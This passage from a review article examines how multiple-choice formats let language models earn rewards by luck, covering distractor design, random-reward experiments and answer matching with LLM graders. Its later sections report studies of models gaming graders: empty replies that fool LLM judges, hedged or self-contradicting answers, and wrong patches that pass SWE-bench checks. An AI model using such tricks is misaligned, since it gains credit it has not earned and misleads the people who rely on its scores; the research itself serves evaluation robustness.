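The discount changed accuracy by less than a point but improved the reasoning a little more. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the improvements in both accuracy and reasoning were significant in a test across all runs and datasets. The results were similar for Aya 8B, a model that can process images. When it trained on four-option questions about where a photograph was taken, the discount raised the share of its right answers that had sound reasoning from 50.2% to 55.2%.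 On three-option questions about when a photograph was taken, the share rose from 52.7% to 57.5%.

The MATH results also suggest that blind luck is only part of the problem. Before training, about 21% of all attempts were right with sound reasoning, and 24% were right with flawed reasoning. After ordinary training, the figures were about 29% and 34%. If every attempt without sound reasoning had been a blind guess among the four options, about 20% of all attempts would have been right by chance before training and 18% afterwards. The actual share of right answers with flawed reasoning exceeded that level by about 5 points before training and 16 points afterwards.

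These estimates are rough, since the judge saw only 200 questions and may have marked minor slips as flawed reasoning. But they are consistent with the model having got better at eliminating options or at finding answers in other unsound ways. With the discount, the excess was still about 14 points. This is unsurprising, because the discount reduces noise from blind guesses but doesn't remove the bias from a shortcut that beats chance, which makes a question look solvable.

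### Why random rewards can seem to work

If a coin flip decides the reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn it, so J is zero and a model shouldn't improve. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded each attempt with 50% probability, whatever its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded right answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve with random rewards, and some got worse.

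Shao and colleagues argue that the rewards strengthened a useful habit the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were much more accurate than the others. Random rewards raised the share to over 90%. They propose that this happened because of clipping, which limits how much each update can change a word's probability. If the probability may grow by at most a fifth, a word with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points, while one with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. Updates from random rewards would then favour whatever the model already tends to write.

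In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. They then created new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, rewards for right answers brought steady progress, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format, which had lowered its initial score.

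Neither explanation seems complete. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words and word fragments in training, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to strong models, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could earn a reward. But in their formula the expected damage equals the useful signal that correct rewards would have given, so the remaining signal is zero on average. Their account can therefore explain why strong models suffer less, but not why they improve.

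*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after training on more specialised material had begun. Both trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, so any difference had to come from the models. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which version had written the attempts, while the later version gained 4.5 or 13.7. Because the problems were new, memorised test questions can't easily explain these results.

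In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run ever exceeded 23% when they removed it. The instruction apparently prompted mathematical habits that some of the random updates strengthened. But the runs varied widely, and picking the best one requires an answer key, so the average gain is a better measure of what random rewards achieve.

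Researchers still dispute the cause, but the finding makes answer formats harder to compare. A model may improve while training on multiple-choice questions even if most of its rewards are lucky, because the training brings out something it could already do. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a comparison run with random rewards and using test questions newer than the model and models from more than one family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

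## Do more options, or better wrong options, improve training?

Developers still train language models on multiple-choice questions, even though a model can guess the right answer by chance. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which about 55% of the training data was multiple-choice questions on science and engineering. Developers who want to keep the format can add more options or make the wrong options more tempting. Guo and colleagues tested both approaches, mainly on Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models are small, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

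They begin with the probability that flawed reasoning still leads to the right option:

(1 − λ)s + λ/k.

Here k is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the probability that the model picks the right option when it follows a preference instead of guessing. s is high when the distractors are so weak that even a model that can't solve the question can rule them out, and low when they are tempting. It can fall below 1/k if a common misconception leads to one of the distractors.

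Suppose a model with flawed reasoning guesses blindly half the time. With two options and a weak distractor that puts s at 90%, it has a 70% chance of picking the right option. Adding eight equally weak distractors that leave s unchanged lowers that chance to 50%. Keeping two options but using a distractor that reduces s to 30% lowers it to 40%. In practice the two remedies overlap, because each added distractor might be a tempting one.

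### Training on two to ten options

Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 for testing. They made versions with two, four, six and eight options by randomly removing wrong options. They trained each model on one version at a time, using GRPO with eight attempts per question, and tested it on all five, including the original. Each cell gives Llama's accuracy and then Qwen2's, in per cent.

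| Options in training | 2 in test | 4 in test | 6 in test | 8 in test | 10 in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 / 77.6 | 67.8 / 64.2 | 60.5 / 56.3 | 54.3 / 49.5 | 52.4 / 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 / 72.2 | 70.0 / 65.2 | 63.8 / 58.2 | 57.4 / 51.9 | 56.2 / 48.6 |
| 6 | 79.6 / 71.2 | 69.6 / 64.4 | 64.1 / 57.5 | 59.2 / 52.7 | 57.9 / 49.7 |
| 8 | 76.8 / 67.7 | 69.7 / 61.6 | 63.9 / 56.3 | 60.9 / 52.1 | 58.2 / 48.4 |
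| 10 | 77.0 / 68.7 | 69.8 / 63.7 | 63.3 / 57.8 | 60.2 / 53.5 | 58.6 / 50.1 |

On the ten-option test, going from two training options to ten raised Llama's score by 6.2 points and Qwen2's by 3.4. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers have overestimated the effect of the number of options. On the two-option test, the models trained on two options did best, and those trained on ten scored 3.3 and 8.9 points lower. If fewer lucky guesses were all that mattered, training on ten options should have given the best score on that test too. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that a model adapts to the number of options it sees in training and does worse when that number changes.

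Correcting for guessing strengthens their argument, because it enlarges score differences far more on a two-option test than on a ten-option test. After this correction, going from two training options to ten lowers Llama's score by 6.6 points on the two-option test and raises it by 6.9 on the ten-option test. Qwen2 loses 17.9 points on the two-option test and gains 3.8 on the ten-option test.

The letters the models chose also point to a mismatch between training and testing. Guo and colleagues gave them ten-option questions whose right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to J. After training on two options, both models picked A and B too often, while after training on ten, their choices were close to even. Some of the drop in accuracy on longer lists therefore probably comes from a habit of choosing early letters rather than worse reasoning. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large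 Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) proposes reducing such habits by training on the same question with its options in different orders and rewarding consistent answers.

But Guo and colleagues found that scores fell faster when training had fewer options than the test than when it had more. A check on the larger Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Before training, it scored 81.9% with two options and 62.6% with ten. Training on two options raised the two-option score to 86.1% but barely changed the ten-option score, which reached 62.9%. Training on ten options raised both scores, to 83.8% and 67.9%.

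Llama averaged 63.1% across all five tests after training on two options and between 65.5% and 66.1% after training on more. Qwen2 averaged between 57.2% and 59.2%, with no clear trend. The claim that the number of options matters little therefore seems fair beyond four options, unless the model will face long lists of options. It is harder to defend between two and four, at least for Llama.

Many of the smaller differences may be noise. With 1,413 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and Guo and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment. Llama did best on every test when it had trained on questions with the same number of options, but its scores on the four-option test differ by less than half a point after training on four, six, eight and ten options. Qwen2 did best with matching numbers of options on only three of the five tests.

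Guo and colleagues also tried to remove the mismatch by having a model write extra distractors. When each model expanded its own two-option training questions to ten options, Llama's score on the ten-option test rose from 52.4% to 56.1% and Qwen2's from 46.7% to 50.7%. Distractors from much larger models worked no better, so they credit the matching format rather than knowledge passed on by a stronger model. But the expansion also cut the chance of a lucky guess in training from 50% to 10%, so the gains could come from the matching format, fewer lucky guesses, or both.

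If a developer doesn't know how many options the model will face, training on a mixture of versions is a reasonable choice. Llama averaged 66.0% across the tests when trained on equal shares of all five versions, and 66.1% when trained on the best single version. Qwen2 averaged 58.8% with the mixture and 59.2% with the best single version.

### Fewer spurious rewards

Adding options did reduce how often flawed reasoning was rewarded. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning in a sample of responses, and people then checked its judgements. The share of responses that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. If flawed attempts had been equally common in both formats and had all ended in blind guesses, the rate would have fallen to a fifth, or 4.8%. The models may have reasoned badly more often with ten options, or they may have had ways of finding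 the right option that don't depend on the length of the list.

Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, preferred many options for a different reason. They made multiple-choice questions from textbooks and other sources by hiding a few steps of an explanation and having GPT-5 write false versions of the missing text. With three options, most of the mathematics questions were too easy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which found flaws in the wrong options instead of working out the missing steps. With nine, the model gave both right and wrong answers in 16 attempts on more than 70% of the questions.

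GRPO needs such a mixture, but a mixture doesn't show that the rewards are worth learning from, because a blind guesser would also produce one on about 85% of nine-option questions. Lu and colleagues used the success rates to choose a format, but did not compare models trained on different numbers of options.

### Weak and strong distractors

To study the quality of distractors separately from their number, Guo and colleagues went back to two options and varied which distractor they kept. To measure how strong each distractor was, they had a model answer each ten-option question eight times. A distractor's strength is its share of the model's wrong answers. If three of the eight answers were wrong and two of those were option F, F has a strength of two thirds.

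The table shows accuracy on the ten-option test, with each model's own answers used to measure strength.

| Options in training | Llama | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer and weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Right answer and random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Right answer and strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Keeping the weakest distractor instead of a random one lowered Qwen2's score by almost seven points and Llama's by three. With two options, blind guessing succeeds half the time in either case, so it can't explain the difference. During training, the models with weak distractors soon answered many questions correctly in all eight attempts, and such questions provide no training signal under GRPO. Their responses also became shorter. When the only wrong option is easy to rule out, a model can answer correctly without working through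 the problem.

The evidence for using the strongest distractor is much weaker. The strongest distractor beat a random one by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen2, both less than the standard error of a single score. Distractors that had fooled DeepSeek-V3.1, a far stronger model, led to scores of 51.1% and 46.4%, slightly below those from random distractors. Guo and colleagues suggest that a distractor works best when it matches the errors of the model being trained, which is plausible, but these differences are also small.

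The experiment by Guo and colleagues mainly shows that useless distractors do harm, though they conclude that strong distractors make training effective even with a 50% chance of guessing right. The quality of the distractors had a larger effect than their number for Qwen2, but the reverse was true for Llama. Going from the weakest distractor to the strongest gained Qwen2 7.1 points and Llama 3.9, while going from one random distractor to all nine gained them 3.4 and 6.2. Even the best two-option training scored lower than ten-option training on this test.

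### Rewriting distractors until they work

Guo and colleagues then developed iterative distractor curation, a method for replacing weak distractors. It leaves the stem, the right answer and the number of options unchanged, and works as follows.

1. The model that will be trained answers the question several times. Distractors that it chose at least once go into a pool.
2. If the pool is too small, a second model writes enough new distractors to fill it. The first model answers again, and any new distractor that it chooses at least once joins the pool.
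3. Once the pool is full, the second model writes a rival to the weakest distractor. The rival takes its place only if it proves stronger.
4. After seven rounds, the program selects the version with the most distractors that fooled the model. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the model answered correctly least often, and it fills any remaining gaps with original distractors.

A search for tempting distractors can easily produce a second right answer, since a model that knows the subject will often choose one. A language model therefore compares each new distractor with the official answer and rejects it if the two mean the same thing. In 35,000 rounds on 5,000 medical questions, this check rejected 652 distractors across 222 questions, including "thiamine" where the official answer was vitamin B1.

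However, the check's instructions tell the model to pass any distractor that differs from the official answer in meaning, specificity, certainty or scope. An equally effective treatment would pass, and a more exact name for the right diagnosis might too. Training would then penalize a correct answer. Guo and colleagues don't report how many such distractors remained.

Their worked example also raises doubts about the measure of strength. It starts with a question about heart murmurs that the model always answered correctly. After several rounds of replacement, the three distractors are identical to the originals, yet they now count as effective. The example may contain a copying error, or the model's choices may vary so much between samples that the same distractor can seem useless in one round and tempting in another. To save time, the model also picks a letter at this stage without reasoning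 first, so a distractor that misleads it here may not do so when it reasons before answering.

Still, the method reduced spurious rewards on MedQA, a set of four-option questions from medical exams. The share of responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning fell from 26.0% to 11.0%. Going from two options to ten had lowered that share by about as much on MMLU-Pro. The seven rounds took about an hour and a half for roughly 10,000 questions, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

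### Better distractors or short answers

A developer could also remove the options and have the model write a short answer. Guo and colleagues compared their method with three versions of this approach. The first removed the options from every MedQA training question. The second did the same after dropping the questions that make no sense without options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". The third used a language model to rewrite each question to ask for a short answer.

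They tested all the models on four multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge and on PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research. The table gives the average score for the four tests and a separate score for PubMedQA.

| Training questions | Qwen2, multiple choice | Qwen2, PubMedQA | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 69.5% | 41.3% | 78.0% |
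| Original options | 33.0% | 72.5% | 42.4% | 77.8% |
| Options removed from all | 33.0% | 72.0% | 43.5% | 78.3% |
| Unsuitable questions dropped, then options removed | 32.9% | 72.9% | 44.0% | 78.5% |
| Rewritten for short answers | 32.7% | 71.2% | 43.4% | 78.8% |
| Improved distractors | 34.8% | 74.0% | 45.5% | 77.6% |

Guo and colleagues report gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points over the untrained models, averaged over all five tests. The advantage of training with the improved distractors over ordinary training on the original options was smaller, at 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama. The advantage over the best short-answer method was 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 1.0 for Llama.

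Repeated runs with improved distractors gave nearly the same averages, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. But they don't show how stable the lead over ordinary training is. The scores that Guo and colleagues list for ordinary training in these runs almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the main results, so the ordinary-training column may be mislabeled.

A developer doesn't seem to need a stronger model to write the distractors. Llama averaged 52.5% over the five tests when it wrote its own, and 51.9% when a 32-billion-parameter model wrote them. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 53.9% after training on the original options and 55.1% with distractors of its own. In law, the same model scored 68.3% with the original options and 71.1% with improved ones, a lead of roughly three questions on a test of only about 100. Guo and colleagues had avoided Qwen2.5 in their main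 experiments because it may have memorised common test questions.

Qwen2 did about equally well on multiple-choice tests whether it trained on short-answer questions or with the original options, and Llama did 1 to 1.6 points better after short-answer training. These results don't fit well with the claim that training and test formats should match. If matching were decisive, both models should have done worse after training without options. Perhaps the unfamiliar format did hurt them, but less than having fewer lucky guesses helped.

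Outside reinforcement learning, better distractors have made a larger difference. Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *SUREON*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the right answers to questions about surgical videos. They had three language models write new distractors in the style of right answers to other questions, so that style no longer gave the answer away. With the same 176,600 training questions, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 39.5%, compared with about 15% by chance. Removing the questions that other models could answer without the video cut the training set to 76,000 and raised accuracy to 48.2%. But the test's distractors came from the same process, so part of the gain may come from a closer match between training and test.

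### Would the gains survive without options?

Four of the five medical tests are multiple choice, which favours a method that trains on options. Better distractors may teach a model more medicine or teach it to compare options more carefully. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Raman and colleagues found that models gain a lot from seeing the options.

PubMedQA does little to settle this question. Guo and colleagues treat it as a short-answer test, but its answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so a model never has to come up with a diagnosis or a treatment. On this test, training with the improved distractors gave Qwen2 its best result and Llama its worst, slightly below Llama's result with no training. They attribute Llama's result to its greater sensitivity to changes of format.

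Training can also raise a multiple-choice score just by changing where a model writes its answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored the responses of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain from training was 22.5 points with commonly used grading programs, but only 4.0 with a program that also recognised answers in running text. The base models had often given the right letter in a sentence, while the trained models put it in the box that the common programs check first. In a 32-billion-parameter pair that used a different training method, almost none of the gain came from this change in where the answer was written.

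Guo and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, so the effect is probably smaller in their results. It would most affect the gains over untrained models. The comparison between original and improved distractors should be fairly reliable, because both groups of models practised answering with a letter. The short-answer models had no such practice, so some of their deficit could be due to format.

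Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that training on multiple-choice questions can help on tests without options. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its existing training questions. Adding their nine-option questions raised its average on six mathematics tests, most of which require a written answer, from 71.7% to 73.8%. Further training on the old questions alone lowered it to 70.4%. But the new questions also added new material, and the run that included them lasted longer (270 steps, compared with 156), so the options themselves may explain little of the gain.

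## Can open-ended answers be graded well enough to replace multiple choice?

If a test shows no options, a model can't guess among them, rule some out or look for clues in their wording, but its answers are harder to grade. With lettered options, a program can grade an answer by comparing two letters. An open-ended answer to the question about bones might be "206", "two hundred and six" or "206 in most adults, though newborns have more", and someone has to decide that all three are right.

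Programs with fixed rules can grade numbers and formulas, but they often reject right answers written in an unexpected way. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, when such a program accepts a mathematics answer, the answer is right at least 99% of the time, but on average the program accepts only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, it accepts 35% to 58% of them. The settings strongly affect the results, with four configurations of widely used checkers accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

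### Matching an answer to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, which leaves the decision to a second language model. It works as follows.

1. The model under test sees the question without its options. It reasons as it likes and puts its final answer between tags.
2. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the final answer and a reference answer, which is the right option from the original test.
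3. The matcher decides whether the two answers mean the same in the context of the question, and replies 1 or 0.

The matcher's instructions require the answer to contain at least as much information as the reference. The answer may be more specific, such as "Labrador" where the reference is "dog", and a number may be off by up to 1%. The matcher does not have to judge whether the answer is true.

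In LLM-as-a-judge, the more familiar method, the second model often has no reference answer. It must then work out whether the answer is right, which can be almost as hard as answering the question. A matcher has a reference, so it usually only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit. But if a task has many right answers, such as drawing a network in which two points are four steps apart, checking the required property directly is easier than comparing the drawing with a reference.

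A judge without a reference answer may also get worse as the models it grades improve. Gupta and Joshi cite one such judge that caught 68% of the wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them.

### How well matchers agree with the truth

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems and compared several ways of scoring it with the program's verdicts. Their measure of agreement, Scott's π, corrects for chance much as the corrected score does. If two graders agree on a share Pₒ of the answers, and m is the average share that they mark as right, then

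Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)² and π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

Pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders marked answers correct at random with probability m. If m is one half, π equals 2Pₒ − 1, the same formula that corrects a true/false test score for guessing. A π of 0.97 then means that the graders agree on 98.5% of the answers.

| Way of scoring the model | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
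| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with a separate true/false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the option that the model rates as the likeliest text | 0.07 |

Whether the grader had the reference answer mattered far more than its size. For ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them. The model's accuracy in free text was about 52%, so these figures imply that this happened on nearly 30% of all questions. Blind guessing among four options would produce this result on only 12% of all questions.

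Judging each option separately gave a total score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but a π of only 0.43. The method often gave the model credit on the wrong questions, which a comparison of average scores would not show.

A program can already grade MATH answers, so the more important test is on answers in ordinary language. Two of the researchers each graded about 800 answers that four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They used web searches and calculators, and needed about a minute for each MMLU-Pro answer. They then kept the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had only one right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

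On these questions, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Scout agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When leading models acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted.

The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so this study shows that a matcher can replace a person grading with an answer key, but it doesn't test the key itself. It also leaves out the questions that are hardest to grade, such as those in EgoSchema, where automatic judges rejected most of a model's free-text answers.

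### Rankings and cost

When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from the GPQA Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best of their 17 models reached only 60%. The models' ranking also changed. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while Gemma-3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that developers optimise the commercial models for chat, where users supply no options. A score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of more than four points, so small changes in rank mean little. Switching between three matchers caused no significant changes.

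Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and with Llama-4-Scout as the matcher it cost less. Most of the cost comes from the tested model's output, and all 17 models wrote more when given options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

### Grading errors bring luck back

A wrong answer that the grader accepts earns the same point as a lucky guess. Suppose the grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones. A model that solves a share p of the questions then has an expected score of

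A = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

If r is zero, this is the solve-or-guess formula with f in place of 1/k. A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers therefore gives an open-ended test the same chance level as a 20-option multiple-choice test. The last column of the table is for a model that solves 20% of the questions.

| Wrong answers accepted | Options with the same chance level | Share of the model's points that are lucky |
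|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 5% | 20 | 17% |
| 10% | 10 | 29% |
| 25% | 4 | 50% |

By this standard, the judge that caught only 17% of wrong answers was much worse than a true/false test, because it accepted the other 83%.

Rejecting some right answers doesn't cancel the effect of accepting wrong ones. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers (f) and rejects 10% of right ones (r), a model that solves 20% of the questions scores 22%, and one that solves 80% scores 73%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 51.

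We can calculate the true share as p = (A − f)/(1 − f − r), but only if we know f and r. The chance level of a multiple-choice question follows from the number of options, whereas a test designer has to measure f by having people check a sample of answers. If f is 5%, a sample of 500 wrong answers gives an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point. The rate may also differ between models, since some write more convincing wrong answers than others, and each model would then need its own correction.

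Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers (a high r), while language models tend to accept wrong ones (a high f). Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. The near-perfect agreement that Chandak and colleagues found therefore applies to the particular matchers and instructions they used, and a different grader needs its own check.

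Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial exams, reports that Claude Opus 5.5's scores closely matched those of the test's usual grader, GPT-5.1. This suggests that the scores don't depend much on which of the two models does the grading, but both could still make the same errors.

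### Answers that exploit the grader

A model could also earn points by exploiting weaknesses in the grader. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave graders the question, the reference answer and a reply with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama3-70B accepted these replies 66% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 51%. GPT-4o accepted 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Larger graders were not always harder to fool, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%.

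Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training a grader on 20,000 extra examples of empty opening sentences marked as wrong. The new grader accepted almost none of the empty replies and still agreed well with human graders. Leaving the question out of the grader's prompt also helped a lot, but the grader may then misjudge answers that match the reference only in the context of the question.

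Less extreme tricks seem to work badly. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had two models write long-winded answers, offer several answers when unsure, or give the right answer first and contradict it later. These tactics mostly lowered the scores from all four matchers tested. When models offered several answers to GPQA Diamond questions, at most 9.4% of the verdicts changed from wrong to right. When the matchers could give partial credit, up to 49% of the answers got a higher mark than the plain versions, so marking answers only right or wrong is safer.

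One matcher, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, gave far higher marks than the others and sometimes passed every answer in a group of questions. Khatore and colleagues used the same instructions for every question. A model that could try many replies and keep those that passed would be a harder test for the matchers.

The wording of the matcher's instructions can make lucky guesses more likely. Chandak and colleagues allow an answer to include correct possibilities beyond the reference. A lenient matcher might then accept a list of guesses, and naming ten countries instead of one would raise the chance of a lucky hit from 0.5% to 5%. Requiring a single final answer would prevent this.

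Rules for grading numerical answers also need care. Raman and colleagues round the reference answer to as many significant figures as the model gives. A model that can estimate only the order of magnitude can then answer to one significant figure and be right about one time in nine. If answers must instead fall within 1% of the reference, a random guess within the right order of magnitude succeeds just under 1% of the time.

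### When the answer key is wrong

A matcher can't detect when its reference answer is wrong or incomplete. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about early reading, researchers found that many models kept giving a valid synonym that the key didn't list. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of a well-known expert test, sorts faulty reference answers into several types, including wrong, incomplete and too vague to check.

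Even mathematics problems written by experts contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the developers addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a research-level set, correcting 135 and removing 12. Multiple-choice tests can have wrong answer keys too, but a model can use the options to infer which answer the examiner probably had in mind.

Longer answers are harder to grade even with a good key. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared the marks that language models and experts gave to students' written solutions. No model matched the expert's mark exactly more than 38% of the time. The most common failure was misjudging how serious an error was, often by giving credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. The success of answer matching on short answers therefore doesn't carry over to essays or proofs.

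### Questions that need their options

"Which of the following" questions make no sense without their options. Some other questions need the options to show how specific the answer should be, or have several right answers, only one of which is listed.

Raman and colleagues removed MMLU-Pro questions that contained phrases referring to the options, and those that didn't end in a full stop or question mark. This left 7,130 of 12,032 questions, or 59%. A program still couldn't grade some of these. For example, one asked whether a court should apply state or federal law, and each option also gave a reason.

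A filter based on phrases also discards questions that a small edit could save. Khatore and colleagues give the example "Which of the following is the body cavity that contains the pituitary gland?", which works well as "Which body cavity contains the pituitary gland?"

Chandak and colleagues were stricter: they had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well each MMLU-Pro question would work without options, and kept the roughly 5,500 that rated well. Of the 800 they then checked themselves, 62% were specific enough and had a single answer. If that sample is representative, about 3,400 questions, or 28% of the original test, are suitable without rewriting. Far fewer questions were left in law, psychology and history, so the converted test measures a different mix of knowledge.

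A smaller test can be more precise if it removes lucky guesses. For a model that solves 20% of the questions, the corrected score on all 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 4.6 points. On the 126 questions that remain after conversion to open-ended form, the standard error would be 3.6 points with perfect grading. For a model that solves 80%, the original test is slightly more precise, with a standard error of 3.4 points compared with 3.6.

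### Answers that are hard to guess

Designers who write new questions can choose answers that are both easy to check and hard to guess. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, which makes them somewhat hard to guess, and FrontierMath answers are much harder. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an article on AI in mathematics that describes writing FrontierMath problems, says that the answer had to be one exact number with at least about 20 digits. One example has about 70. Epoch AI describes the rule a little more loosely. The model submits a short Python program that returns the answer, which is often but not always an integer or a formula.

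A right answer doesn't prove sound reasoning, even when the answer is a 20-digit number that a blind guess has practically no chance of matching. Models can run code during the test, so a model could calculate a few small cases, spot a pattern and extend it to the large case without knowing why it holds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes this objection to FrontierMath and similar tests, and argues for grading proofs instead.

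The format also limits which questions a test can include. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems in mathematics require proving a general statement, and no single number can show that someone has found a proof. Even problems with checkable solutions can be hard to grade. Two were withdrawn in July 2026 because their checking programs would have missed too many correct solutions.

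*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the test that *HLE-Verified* revises, has 2,500 expert-written questions. Of these, 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require a short, exact answer. OpenAI's o3-mini checks the answers against the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction instead of a decimal. When a model got a draft question right through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change it, for example by altering the number of options.

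Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions would earn at most 4.8% of the total marks, yet GPT-4o scored only 2.7% when the test came out. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong or, for multiple choice, answered worse than chance on average, which pushed early scores down. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores close to zero are weak evidence of progress.

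Some of the exact answers are also easy to guess. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The model must write a number, but only a few small numbers are plausible, so the chance of a lucky guess may be closer to that of a multiple-choice question than to that of an AIME question.

### What developers report now

Leading developers have dropped some older tests from their announcements. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and notes that recent reports favour GPQA Diamond, *Humanity's Last Exam* and the ARC-AGI puzzles. The change seems to be more about difficulty than format, since the dropped MATH-500 uses open-ended answers and the favoured GPQA Diamond is multiple choice.

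*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic now considers GPQA Diamond saturated too, after announcing a score of 94% for a new model in June 2026. Most of the other results in that announcement came from programming, web research and mathematics. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, still included GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam* in its main index that month.

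*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in 2026, leads with three tests that aren't multiple choice: FrontierMath's hardest problems, the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and ExploitBench, a computer security test. The model scored 98% on the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Tests in which a model carries out a task don't let it guess among options, but they still need a reliable check of the result. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites an audit that found flawed checks in seven of ten such tests. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a program change that passed the checks but was known to be wrong. That attacker was looking for loopholes, so a model trying only to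 solve the tasks would probably benefit from them less often.

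## Does training on open-ended answers work better than training on options?

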